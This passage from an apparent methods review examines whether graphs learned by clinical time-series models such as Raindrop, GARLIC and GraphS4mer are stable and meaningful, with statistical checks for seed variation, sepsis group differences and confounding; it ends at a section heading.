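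Most researchers don't use this ideal method. They train a model for each candidate and compare the forecast errors, which adds noise. Qian and Qian proved that this comparison is guaranteed to find the right structure only if the gap is more than twice the largest mistake in any candidate's estimated error. In 450,000 simulated choices, none of the 97,238 that met this condition was wrong, but 19.48% of the others were. GARLIC's AUROC on P19 typically varied by 0.8 points between runs, so comparing single runs could not show that one graph was better by 0.1 points.

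### What minimising prediction error guarantees

Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, proved a more general result about models such as GTS, which learn a probability for each edge. They assume that a graph A is drawn at random from a true distribution P*, and that a function f* turns the input x and the graph into the output y. The model learns its own function f and distribution of graphs, which together give a distribution of possible outputs. It summarises this distribution as one prediction. The best summary is the mean if training minimises squared error, and the median if it minimises absolute error.

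Their proposition is that

model's P(y | x) = true P(y | x) ⇒ prediction error is minimal

but the reverse does not hold. A model that has the right distribution of outputs makes the smallest possible error. But a model can also reach that minimum with the wrong distribution of outputs, and therefore with the wrong edge probabilities, as long as its mean or median is right.

A model can minimise absolute error without learning the correct probability of an edge. Suppose that a single edge exists 75% of the time, and that the output is 10 with it and 4 without it. The median output is 10, so always predicting 10 minimises the average absolute error, which is then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. A model that predicts its median output will predict 10 whether it gives the edge a probability of 0.51, 0.75 or 0.99, so its error is the same in each case.

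Manenti and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulated network of 12 nodes, in which every possible edge had a true probability of either 0 or 0.75. They gave the model the correct function and varied the probability it assigned to the edges whose true probability was 0.75. The absolute error was statistically the same for every value from 0.725 upwards. A model could therefore assign these edges a probability close to 1, although they were absent a quarter of the time, without losing accuracy.

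They also proved that a different loss can recover the true probabilities. This loss compares the model's whole distribution of outputs with the observed one, and is zero only if the two match. The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the true function and the true distribution of graphs, and that it already has the correct function. For at least some share of the inputs, every possible graph must also lead to a different output.

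Clinical data probably violate all three conditions. Nobody knows the function that links a patient's readings to sepsis, or whether a given network can represent it. Without the correct function, a model could even assign high probabilities to absent edges and low probabilities to real ones, and compensate in its other parameters. The condition on outputs fails for a sepsis label, because 34 sensors allow 2¹¹²² graphs but the label has only two values. Forecasting all the sensors gives much richer outputs, but sensors that nearly duplicate each other, such as the blood pressures, would still make some graphs almost impossible to tell apart.

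These conditions are sufficient for recovery, but a model may succeed without meeting them all. When Manenti and colleagues trained the function and the graph together, the learned probabilities were still within 0.04 of the true ones on average. But the model had the same architecture as the process that generated the data, and was trained on 28,000 complete examples.

### GARLIC's graphs differ between seeds

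Wang and colleagues report that the matrix GARLIC learns from intensive care data varies between random seeds. They attribute this to redundant physiological signals, which allow several small sets of edges to reconstruct the readings about equally well. The penalty on edge weights leads each run to keep one of these sets. They interpret the variation as "multiple valid subgraphs that support the same functional goal" rather than instability in the model.

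That is a reasonable account of the predictions, which were about equally accurate in all runs, but it is less reassuring about the explanations. GARLIC's importance scores depend on the matrix, so two runs could give a patient the same risk of sepsis but attribute it to different readings. Here, "valid" can only mean sufficient for the task, and even that has to be tested. Researchers could freeze the matrix from one run and train the rest of a new model around it. If the matrices from all five runs work equally well, they are interchangeable. If a random matrix with the same number of edges also works, the model doesn't need any of these particular sets of edges.

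To get a more stable result, Wang and colleagues averaged the P19 matrices from five seeds, entry by entry. They list 16 of the 1,122 possible edges between different sensors in the averaged matrix. Five of the 16 start at systolic pressure, one at mean pressure and none at diastolic pressure. Since these three sensors carry much of the same information, another five seeds might divide the edges among them differently. The list doesn't include Raindrop's edge from respiration rate to potassium. Its absence doesn't confirm that edge, but doesn't refute it either, because the edge came from a comparison of patients with and without sepsis.

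Averaging graphs that differ between runs can be misleading. Suppose three runs give systolic pressure a weight of 0.5 and mean pressure a weight of 0, and two runs do the opposite. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the figure shows two moderate edges, although every run had one strong edge and one absent edge. An average of 0.2 could also come from five weights of 0.2, or from one weight of 1.0 and four zeros. Publishing the number of runs that contained each edge would distinguish these cases.

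GARLIC's weights also don't have a common scale across runs. One run may learn summaries of lactate twice as large as another's and use weights half as large, which gives the same messages. The summaries may also have opposite signs in two runs, so a weight of 0.6 in one and −0.6 in the other can have the same effect, even though they average to zero.

The average therefore shows which weights this training procedure tends to produce on these patients. Edges that are strong and have the same sign in every run will stand out. But the average matrix isn't part of any trained model, so it can't explain any particular prediction. It also doesn't measure how much the graph would change with a different sample of patients.

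### Recovering a known graph

Simulations can test something that hospital data can't, which is whether a method finds the right graph when one exists. Lerner, Feydy and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series*, did this for StructGP. StructGP is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that forecasts a whole distribution of possible curves for each sensor. It builds the curve of sensor v from independent sources of random noise, one for each sensor:

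curve of v = sum over u of (noise source u, smoothed by the filter Hᵥᵤ)

Hᵥᵤ(lag) = Sᵥᵤ exp(−lag² / ℓᵥᵤ)

The number Sᵥᵤ sets how strongly the noise source of sensor u affects sensor v, and ℓᵥᵤ sets how far the effect spreads over time. If Sᵥᵤ is zero, the graph has no edge from u to v. The graph in StructGP also cannot contain loops, so if urea has an edge to creatinine, no chain of edges can lead from creatinine back to urea.

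Lerner and colleagues proved that under these rules, only one graph fits the full distribution of the data if the measurement times are rich enough and the noise can be separated from the signal. The proof relies on the ban on loops, a strong assumption because the body regulates itself through feedback. The ban did not make forecasts worse overall. On records of patients with septic shock, StructGP forecast about as well with three sensors as a version that allowed loops and had no penalty on edges (average errors of 0.68 and 0.65), and far better with 18 sensors (0.63 and 3.02).

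The proof assumes unlimited data, so the researchers also simulated patients with 10 sensors and 25 readings per sensor. They counted how many edges they would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. With 1,000 patients, the median count was zero, so the learned graph was exactly right in at least half of the repetitions. These conditions were favourable because the researchers generated the data from StructGP's own equations and gave the model the true amount of noise.

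In another experiment, Lerner and colleagues kept the 1,000 simulated patients but took the measurement times from real MIMIC-IV records. Recovery got worse but remained good. Real data are harder still because measurement times depend on the patient's condition (informative sampling), and the experiment assigned them without regard to it.

*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on simulated springs, oscillators, neurons and genes. The paper's own method, NOGI, learns one matrix of edge weights together with equations for how the system changes over time. The table shows how well five methods ranked real edges above absent ones in random networks of 100 nodes. The scores are AUPRC, given as the mean and standard deviation over three runs. About 4% of the possible edges were real, so random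 guessing would score about 4.

| Method | Springs | Oscillators | Genes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOGI | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| AIDD | 99 ± 0 | 74 ± 9 | 100 ± 0 | 18 ± 24 |
| NGM | 11 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 6 ± 0 |
| SCOTCH | 4 ± 0 | 8 ± 1 | 16 ± 1 | 14 ± 2 |
| MTGNN | 12 ± 1 | 14 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 13 ± 2 |

NOGI recovers the graph on all four systems. AIDD fails on neurons, which no one could have predicted from its results on springs and genes. Similar scores across runs don't guarantee recovery either, since NGM scored about 6 on neurons in every run.

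NOGI was also unreliable on one network of 10 neurons with a different layout, where its AUROC averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 37. Two nearly perfect runs and one run at about 36, which is worse than guessing, would produce these figures. Someone who trained the model only once could not have known which kind of run they had.

MTGNN is the most relevant method here because researchers also use it on clinical data. Its AUROC for finding edges was 50 or 51 on all four systems in the table, no better than chance. Yet on the gene system it had the lowest root-mean-square forecast error of all the methods Sun and colleagues compared, including NOGI. A model can therefore forecast accurately even when the graph it learns is essentially random.

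Changing the starting graph leads to a similar conclusion. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond All-to-All*, built a forecasting model called CDT that starts from a graph found by a causal discovery algorithm and adjusts it during training. On electricity transformer data, its squared error was 0.406, compared with 0.418 when they froze the initial graph and 0.425 when they started from random weights, an increase of under 5%. A random start raised the error by 5% on weather data and 7% on electricity consumption data.

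The researchers present these differences as evidence that a causal starting graph helps, and it did help a little. But the model forecast almost as well from a random start, so the results give little reason to trust the causal graph. The errors alone don't show whether the runs ended with the same graph. In another test on the weather data, removing 30% of the initial edges raised the error by up to about 18% if the graph stayed fixed, but much less if the model could adjust it. The initial graph can therefore matter when it is fixed, but a model that can adjust it can reach a similar error in other ways.

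Hospital data also have problems that most of these simulations leave out. When Sun and colleagues added noise to the neuron system, NOGI, AIDD and NGM all failed to recover the graph, even at the lowest noise level, a thousandth of the signal's power. With 10% of the neurons hidden, NOGI's AUPRC was 95, 97 or 5, depending on which were hidden. Sparse data were less of an obstacle. NOGI still scored 87 on springs after the researchers deleted 95% of the time points, but these deletions were random.

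### Agreement between seeds can also mislead

When the true graph is unknown, researchers can at least check whether training with different seeds gives similar graphs. Sun and colleagues took the strongest 4% of edges from each of three runs and measured the overlap between these lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no edges in common. The table shows the results for NOGI with different strengths of the penalty on edge weights.

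| System | Penalty strength | Jaccard index | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 10⁻⁷ | 0.97 | 100 |
| Springs | 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 | 39 |
| Springs | 10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 25 |
| Neurons | 10⁻⁹ | 0.96 | 100 |
| Neurons | 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | 36 |
| Neurons | 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 8 |

Low agreement went with poor recovery here, but high agreement did not always mean good recovery. At the strongest penalty, the runs agreed closely on graphs that were mostly wrong, possibly because a strong penalty sets most weights to zero and the computer then fills the rest of each list with tied edges in the same order. Researchers should check for such ties. A shared bias in the model could also make every run repeat the same mistake.

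Agreement was still useful for choosing the penalty. In all five systems tested, the setting with the most agreement recovered the graph about as well as the best setting. Stability is therefore a reasonable requirement for a graph, but it doesn't show that the edges are real.

### A stability check for clinical graphs

To check whether retraining gives the same graph, researchers need two sets of runs. In the first, they retrain the model on the same patients with different random seeds. In the second, they also draw a new sample of training patients with replacement for each run, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They should sample whole patients rather than individual readings, because readings from one patient are not independent. If the graphs agree within the first set but not within the second, they depend on which patients were in the training data.

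Twenty runs of each kind would be a sensible minimum. If an edge has probability p of being among the strongest in any one run, it has probability pⁿ of being among the strongest in all n runs. With five runs, an edge with a p of only 55% would still be among the strongest every time in about 5% of cases, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With 20 runs, p would have to be about 86% to give the same 5% chance. Five runs can therefore reveal an unstable graph, but they are too few to show that an edge is dependable.

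For a published figure, the most relevant measure is the overlap between the top edges from each training run, counting as many edges as the figure shows. Researchers should also report the rank correlation across all edges, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. This correlation can be low even when the strong edges agree, because hundreds of weak edges may change rank at random. For models with negative weights, researchers should use absolute values for both measures and separately count how often an edge's sign changes.

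The overlap has to be compared with chance. Two lists of k edges, each drawn at random from N possible edges, share k²/N on average. The published Raindrop comparison shows 50 edges, and P19 has 1,122 possible edges between different sensors, so two random lists would share 50²/1,122, or about 2.2 edges, for a Jaccard index of 2.2/97.8, or about 0.02. If two real runs shared 20 edges, the index would be 20/80 = 0.25. They would share about nine times as many edges as expected by chance, so the graphs would have something in common, but 30 of the 50 edges in one figure would still be missing from the other.

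Longer lists of edges overlap more by chance. Raindrop keeps 578 of 1,156 edges for each patient, including those from a sensor to itself. Two random selections of this size would share 289 edges on average, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.33. An index of 0.25 would therefore be below chance for the edges kept after pruning, though well above chance for the 50 strongest edges.

Even this baseline may be too easy to beat. If all the strong edges in both runs start from the same five sensors, perhaps because the formula gives those sensors large weights, each run's top 50 edges come from only 5 × 33 = 165 candidates. Two random lists of 50 drawn from those candidates would share about 15 edges, so an overlap of 20 would be much less impressive. Researchers can account for this by shuffling the receiving sensors separately for each sender and recalculating the overlap.

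When sensors are redundant, researchers should also compare the runs by groups of sensors. In the blood pressure example, the edges to lactate changed from run to run, but the weights from the two pressures always added up to 0.8. If researchers add up the messages that each group sends, they may find a stable connection from blood pressure to lactate even though neither edge is stable. They should choose the groups from medical knowledge or from correlations in the readings before looking at the graphs, since otherwise they could keep regrouping the sensors until the runs appeared to agree.

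## Comparing graphs between patients with different outcomes

A class-difference graph is the average graph of one group of patients minus the average graph of another. Researchers use it to summarize hundreds of patients' graphs as a claim about a disease, such as which connections change in sepsis. The difference can come from the disease, but also from chance, training on the disease label, or other differences between the groups.

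### Raindrop's sepsis graphs

Zhang and colleagues drew one average graph for the 173 P19 test patients with sepsis and another for the 3,708 without, leaving out edges with an average weight below 0.1. They noticed lower edge weights around pulse oximetry, diastolic pressure and arterial carbon dioxide in the group without sepsis.

A second figure shows the 50 edges with the largest absolute differences between the two averages. The paper describes the edge from systolic pressure to arterial oxygen saturation, like the one from respiration rate to potassium, as informative for telling the groups apart. According to the caption, darker edges are more crucial to the classification, but the colours show only how large the difference is.

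The rule about averages below 0.1 can hide the most distinctive edges. Suppose an edge has a weight of 0.6 in 15% of septic patients and is absent in everyone else. Its average among septic patients is 0.09, so it isn't drawn. The rule could also exaggerate differences. If the researchers set small averages to zero before subtracting, an edge with averages of 0.11 and 0.09 would appear to differ by 0.11 instead of 0.02. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

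The group without the label also seems to include some patients with sepsis. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* counts 2,932 septic patients in the public data, but Raindrop's version has only 1,623 positives. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,533 patients because of the length of their records. Unless at least 1,309 of these had sepsis, some septic patients are in the group without the label. They would be a small share of that group, so they would only slightly blur a real difference.

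### How large a difference chance produces

Ranking edges by their difference always produces a top 50, even if sepsis has no effect on the graph. Zhang and colleagues reported no significance test for any edge. If they had tested all 1,156 possible edges at the usual 5% level, about 58 would have passed by chance, more than the 50 shown in the figure.

The size of chance differences depends on how much an edge weight varies between patients, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for every edge. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages varies by chance, is then

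0.2 × √(1/173 + 1/3,708) ≈ 0.016

The figures in the table hold if the edges vary independently and none of them truly differs between the groups. The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

| | Standard errors | Difference in edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fiftieth-largest difference | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| Typical largest difference | 3.4 | 0.05 |
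| Difference an edge needs to pass the corrected test | 4.1 | 0.06 |

If the edge from respiration rate to potassium had an average weight of 0.40 in septic patients and 0.36 in the others, the difference would be unremarkable, even though it would easily put the edge in the top 50. Chance alone would produce larger differences elsewhere in the graph. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of septic patients, so adding patients without sepsis would hardly reduce it.

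Picking the largest differences also exaggerates them. An edge with a true difference of 0.02 can enter this top 50 only if its measured difference exceeds 0.03 by chance, so the figure would show that difference as at least 1.5 times its true size.

Raindrop's edges are not independent, because all the edges that leave respiration rate depend on the same respiration readings. The expected number of false positives is still 58, but they tend to come in clusters. In the extreme case, where a sensor's 34 outgoing edges all move together, about 17% of graph comparisons would produce no false positives and the rest would produce 34 or more. A sensor with many differing edges may therefore look important in the disease, but a single chance difference in its readings could produce them all.

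### Distances between patients' graphs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether patients with the same label have similar graphs. They combined the 1,623 septic patients in P19 with an equal number of randomly chosen patients without sepsis, and repeated the selection five times. For each pair of graphs, they calculated the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in edge weights. The average distance was (8.6 ± 1.7) × 10⁻⁵ among septic patients and (12.9 ± 3.1) × 10⁻⁵ between septic and non-septic patients. They concluded that graphs are similar within a class and dissimilar across classes.

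This conclusion needs a third number, the average distance among patients without sepsis. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of two groups, their mean squared distances are

within group 1 = 2v₁

within group 2 = 2v₂

between groups = v₁ + v₂ + (distance between the group averages)²

Suppose both groups have the same average, but their variances are 1 and 4. The mean squared distance is 2 within the first group, 8 within the second and 5 between them. The 5 is larger than the 2 only because the second group is more spread out, so comparing just those two numbers would wrongly suggest that the groups are separate. Subtracting the mean of the two within-group distances from the between-group distance avoids this error and gives 5 − (2 + 8)/2 = 0.

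Raindrop's results could have the same explanation. If we treat the published averages as typical distances, a difference in spread alone would produce both numbers, provided the graphs of patients without sepsis typically differed from one another by about 16 × 10⁻⁵. That is plausible because this group includes everyone in intensive care for some other reason.

The comparison also included patients used to develop the model. Only 173 of the 1,623 septic patients were in the test set, and the other 1,450 had been used to train the model or to choose its best version. Half of the patients in every training batch were septic, so each septic patient in the training set appeared about 23 times as often as a patient without sepsis. This repetition may have made their graphs more alike than those of new septic patients would be.

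The distances are also surprisingly small. If the published values are ordinary Euclidean distances, no edge's average weight could differ by more than about 0.00013 between septic and other patients in this sample, because the distance between two group averages can't exceed the average distance between their members. Raindrop also prunes different edges for different patients, and if one patient lacks an edge that has a weight of 0.1 in another, their graphs must be at least 0.1 apart.

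The researchers may have divided the distances by the number of edges or patients, as they did in the formula for the similarity penalty. If so, the ratio between the two distances would still be meaningful, but their absolute size would not. If they didn't rescale the distances, the penalty may have made the graphs almost identical, and the 50 largest differences shown in the figure would be about a ten-thousandth.

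The meaning of the ± values is also unclear. The paper reports an average distance of 8.6 ± 1.7 among septic patients, but if every selection included all 1,623 of them, that average should not have changed. The 1.7 may describe variation between patients, or the researchers may have resampled the septic patients as well. Without knowing which, readers can't use these values to judge whether the difference between 8.6 and 12.9 is larger than chance would produce.

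### The missing heart-rate node

None of the top 50 edges in Raindrop's figure begins or ends at heart rate. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that heart rate "is stable whether the patient will get sepsis or not". The inference doesn't follow, because an edge outside the top 50 can still differ between patients who develop sepsis and those who don't.

One missing sensor is also about what we would expect by chance. Of the 1,156 possible edges, 67 start or end at heart rate, and a random selection of 50 edges would miss all 67 about 5% of the time. The same is true for each of the other sensors, so a random selection would leave out one or two of the 34 on average.

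Heart rate could differ between the two groups even if all its edges had the same weights in both. Suppose an edge from heart rate has a weight of 0.5 in every patient, and the signal it scales is 1.0 in patients without sepsis and 1.6 in patients with it. The messages are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the model receives different information although the graphs look the same. Heart rate can also raise the predicted risk through its own node, without any edge.

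Raindrop computes the outgoing edge weights from the heart-rate readings, but a difference in heart rate would change them only if the model had learned to make its attention sensitive to heart rate. When several vital signs have readings at the same hour, the model also divides its attention among them. If they all became abnormal together, heart rate's share could stay the same.

Clinical practice gives little reason to expect the same heart rate in both groups. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline recommends screening hospital patients with NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS rather than qSOFA. All four scores include heart rate, while qSOFA uses only mental state, systolic pressure and respiratory rate (*Biomarker-Based Assessment Model for Detecting Sepsis*). The guideline also lists a fast heart rate among the signs of unstable septic shock. *Associations of Heart Rate Trajectories with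 Mortality and AKI Occurrence* describes an abnormal heart rate as one of the earliest and most common signs of sepsis.

Other models trained on the same competition data do use heart rate. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) compared several types of neural network. Heart rate was among the most influential variables in all five types that they examined with SHAP, and it had the highest attention weight in their best model. The SHAP result is stronger evidence, because they found that attention sometimes favoured vital signs merely because they were measured often.

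The evidence on heart rate is mixed. *The diagnostic and prognostic value of soluble ST2 in Sepsis* found no significant difference in heart rate between 76 patients with sepsis and 37 without, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. In *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, heart rate was not among the ten most important inputs of a model trained on MIMIC-III. *Rethinking rate-related myocardial injury in sepsis* calls heart rate a non-specific marker because fever, pain and fluid loss also affect it. However, a non-specific sign can still be more common in sepsis, and heart rate can differ between groups without adding much to a model that already includes lactate and blood pressure.

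Researchers can settle the question for P19 without a graph. The dataset contains hourly heart rates, so they can compare the averages and the changes over time in patients with and without the label.

### Differences that come from training

Zhang and colleagues interpret the differences between the two average graphs as a sign that Raindrop extracts relationships specific to the label. This is reasonable as a claim about the model, because training rewards edges that help separate the two groups. If researchers trained Raindrop to predict which of two hospitals a patient was in, the graphs would probably differ by hospital, but that would not show that the patients' physiology differed.

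The same thing happens in models without sensor graphs. When Taparugssanagorn and colleagues plotted patients by their original measurements, those with and without sepsis overlapped substantially. When they plotted the same patients by the internal representations their model used just before making its prediction, the groups were much further apart, because training had emphasised whatever distinguished the two labels.

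Walke, Steinbach and colleagues (2025), in *Edges are all you need*, trained graph attention networks to recognise sepsis from blood counts. The nodes in their graphs were successive blood counts from one patient, not sensors. After training, blood counts with the same label had a relatively large influence on each other, while those with different labels had little. Here too, the learned connections reflected the labels the model was trained to predict.

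A model can produce group differences among its training patients even when the labels are meaningless. If researchers assign the sepsis label at random, a flexible network can memorise some of the assignments, and may use its edge weights to do so. The average graphs of the two random groups would then differ among the training patients, but not systematically among new ones. Zhang and colleagues used only test patients for their average graphs, so this problem does not affect that part of their comparison.

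### What group averages hide

An average graph may not resemble any patient's graph. Suppose half of the septic patients have a weight of 0.8 on the edge from lactate to blood pressure and 0 on the edge from creatinine to urea, and the other half have the reverse. Both edges then have an average weight of 0.4, although no patient has that weight on either edge.

If every patient without sepsis has a weight of 0.4 on both edges, the class-difference graph will show no difference, even though anyone could tell from a single patient's graph which group the patient belongs to. A histogram of the weights in each group would show the two types of septic patient. Researchers could publish histograms for the few edges they discuss by name, since histograms of all 1,156 edges would be unreadable.

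### Testing a difference between groups

A sound comparison uses patients whose data were not used to train the model. P19's test set contains only 173 septic patients, but researchers can include all 1,623 by dividing the full dataset into ten parts and training ten models, each on nine parts, then using each model to produce graphs for the patients in the remaining part. If edge weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, this lowers the smallest difference between group averages that passes the Bonferroni correction from about 0.06 to 0.02. Researchers should calculate the difference between group averages within each model before combining the differences, because edge weights from different models may not be on the same scale.

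Researchers can then estimate how large a difference would arise by chance by shuffling the sepsis labels among the patients and repeating the comparison. Shuffling only the labels of held-out patients takes seconds per repetition and tests whether the trained model's graphs are related to sepsis in new patients. If researchers instead shuffle the labels before training and retrain the model each time, the test also accounts for differences that arise from memorising patients or selecting the best version of the model. Raindrop's distance test would have needed this slower method because it included training patients.

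The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 retrained models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A model trained on random labels may produce edge weights that hardly vary between patients, which would make the observed difference look more significant than it is. Dividing each difference by its standard error reduces this problem.

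Researchers can correct for the number of edges by recording the largest standardised difference anywhere in the graph after each shuffle. An edge then counts as significantly different between the groups if its standardised difference in the unshuffled data is larger than 95% of these maxima. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at about 5%. It also accounts for correlations between edges, because each shuffle reassigns patients' whole graphs rather than individual edges.

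This is a strict standard for an exploratory figure with 50 edges. Researchers may prefer to accept some false edges and limit their share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. If researchers publish 50 of 1,156 edges and want to expect no more than 10% of them to be false, the fiftieth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.1 × 50/1,156, or about 0.004. By chance alone, it would be around 0.04. In the earlier example with 173 septic patients, the fiftieth-largest difference would have to be about 0.044 instead of 0.03.

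### Groups of connected edges

Brain-scan researchers have the same problem because they compare connections between many pairs of brain regions. *Acute and Chronic Effects of Betel Quid Chewing on Brain Functional Connectivity* compares 94 regions, which form 4,371 pairs. About 219 of these would pass a 5% test by chance. The study uses the network-based statistic, which tests groups of connected edges rather than each edge separately.

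In *Functional brain rewiring and altered cortical stability in ulcerative colitis*, researchers tested every connection for a difference between patients and healthy people, and kept those with a p-value below 0.0001. They then identified components, which are sets of regions linked by the remaining connections, and counted the connections in each. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to estimate how large a component could arise by chance.

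Researchers who applied the method to Raindrop might find a component of 30 edges around the blood pressures and blood gases. If only 1% of shuffles produced a component at least that large, they could report a difference in that part of the graph. They could not say that any particular edge differed, such as the one from respiration rate to potassium, because the test applies only to the component as a whole.

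The result also depends on the threshold that edges must pass in the first step. *Discriminating cognitive status in Parkinson's disease through functional connectomics and machine learning* notes that this threshold is often arbitrary. The researchers started with a strict threshold and tried more lenient ones if they found nothing. This can reveal weaker effects, but each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. The shuffled data should therefore go through the same sequence of thresholds. *Graph-Theoretical Signature from Neural and Vascular Signals* deals with a similar problem. The researchers applied the method to three types of brain network, so they divided the 5% significance level by three.

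In Raindrop, if septic patients breathe faster, many edges from respiration rate could change at once and form a large component. The component would be statistically real, but it might reflect a change in one sensor rather than in how the sensors relate to each other. Researchers should check whether a component still stands out after they account for each sensor's average value.

### Comparing similar patients

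A difference that passes these tests may still not be specific to sepsis. Septic patients tend to be more severely ill than other patients in intensive care, so an edge may differ between the groups because of severity. The table gives an invented example for one edge.

| | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are moderately ill | 90% | 30% |
| Share who are severely ill | 10% | 70% |
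| Edge weight if moderately ill | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Edge weight if severely ill | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average edge weight | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The average edge weights differ by 0.06. With 173 septic patients, this difference would pass even the Bonferroni correction if the standard error were slightly smaller. But among patients with the same severity, sepsis makes no difference to the edge weight. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this, because the label and the edge weight are in fact associated.

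Researchers can match each septic patient with one or more equally ill patients without sepsis. The sepsis label of Reyna and colleagues depends on a rise in an organ failure score, so matching on that score at the onset of sepsis would remove part of the difference that defines the groups. Researchers can avoid this by measuring severity earlier, such as in the first hours of intensive care. Instead of matching, they could adjust for severity statistically, as *Overconnectivity of the right Heschl's and inferior temporal gyrus* does for other characteristics in a network-based statistic.

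The comparison also needs to match patients on record length and number of measurements. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Based on Machine Learning Algorithm* (Zhao, Shen and Wang, 2021) removed length of stay from its inputs because septic patients generally stay longer in intensive care. In Raindrop, the time of each reading affects its attention weight, so a longer record can change an edge's average weight even if the patient's condition stays the same. In *Real-Time Prediction of Sepsis in Critical Trauma Patients*, the most influential input was the time since staff last recorded the patient's oxygen supply, which shows how much measurement habits can affect a sepsis model.

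Another useful comparison is between septic and non-septic patients with the same predicted risk. If an edge's weight differs between the two groups overall but not at equal predicted risk, the weight mainly reflects that risk. The edge may still help produce the prediction, but the class-difference graph would add little information beyond the risk score.

Researchers should repeat the whole comparison with several seeds and report how often each edge appears in the top 50 with the same sign. But more seeds don't add patients. If the 173 septic patients in the test set happen to breathe unusually fast, all 20 models could show the same difference, and it could still be absent in another 173 septic patients.

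### Seizures, sleep stages and heart rhythms

*Modeling Multivariate Biosignals With Graph Neural Networks and Structured State Space Models* (2022) compares learned graphs between medical conditions in three other kinds of recording. Its model, GraphS4mer, detects seizures from 19 scalp electrodes, identifies sleep stages from 16 signals, and recognises abnormal heart rhythms from a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG).

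The researchers averaged the graphs for each condition, subtracted the average graph for a normal or waking state, and took the mean absolute difference across edges. Clinical experts then reviewed the results.

| Condition | Compared with | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Focal seizure, which starts in one part of the brain | no seizure | 0.008 |
| Generalised seizure | no seizure | 0.013 |
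| Lightest sleep stage (N1) | awake | 0.028 |
| Deep sleep (N3) | awake | 0.044 |
| First-degree heart block, a subtle change in the ECG | normal ECG | 0.014 |
| Left bundle branch block, a pronounced change | normal ECG | 0.033 |

In each pair, the condition that the researchers expected to differ more from normal did so. This is a better starting point than Raindrop's comparison, because the medical literature already suggests what the order should be. But if the order in each pair were random, all three pairs would still match the researchers' expectations one time in eight, and the paper gives no significance test. The researchers could have tested this more strongly by asking cardiologists to rank all eight abnormal ECG classes in advance, then comparing that ranking with the graphs.

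They also used only test recordings that the model had classified correctly, which can create a difference between the groups where none exists. Suppose a model predicts seizures at random, and an edge has a weight of 0.6 when it predicts a seizure and 0.4 when it doesn't. The average weight is 0.5 both for recordings with seizures and for those without. If researchers keep only the correct predictions, the averages become 0.6 and 0.4. GraphS4mer is far better than random, so the effect is probably smaller, but the selection still favours graphs that match the label. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by including all their test patients.

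Group size also matters, because the average absolute difference between two groups is above zero even when they differ only by chance, and it is larger when the groups are smaller. The ECG test set contained 23 recordings with left bundle branch block, 72 with first-degree heart block and 92 normal ones. If edge weights varied equally in all groups, chance differences from the normal group would be about 1.5 times as large for bundle branch block as for first-degree heart block. The published difference was 2.4 times as large, so group size could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

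The sleep test set contained 4,725 recordings of 30 seconds each, from only five people. Recordings from the same person are not independent, so a permutation test has to account for how they are grouped by person. The researchers could check whether, in each person, deep sleep differed more from wakefulness than light sleep did. If it did in all five, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, which is still just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The seizure recordings came from 45 people, which allows a more informative test.

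The researchers interpret the larger difference for generalised seizures as a sign that activity across the brain is more synchronised. An absolute difference can't show this, because it is the same whether edges become stronger or weaker. The way GraphS4mer computes its edges adds to the problem:

edge weight = 0.6 × nearest-neighbour graph + 0.4 × attention weight

The nearest-neighbour graph connects each electrode to the two electrodes whose learned representations are most similar to its own. The attention weights add up to 1 for each electrode, so they can't all rise together when the whole brain synchronises. The model also removes edges with a combined weight below 0.1, so an edge outside the nearest-neighbour graph needs an attention weight of at least 0.25 to be kept, almost five times the average of 0.053. Most of the remaining edges therefore probably come from the nearest-neighbour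 graph. That makes them more relevant to synchrony than Raindrop's edges, because they depend on how similar two electrodes are, although the model compares learned representations rather than the signals themselves.

The model can also detect seizures without these differences. When the researchers replaced the learned graphs with a fixed one based on the distances between electrodes, AUROC fell only from 90.6 to 89.9 (p = 0.79). The fixed graph was the same for every recording, so it contained no information about seizures. For sleep stages, the learned graphs improved the results, with an average F1 score of 0.818 compared with 0.765 for a graph based on the similarity of the raw signals (p = 0.0002). There is therefore better evidence that the learned graphs help the model classify sleep stages, but the differences between stages in these graphs come from only five sleepers.

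## What an edge can reflect besides physiology

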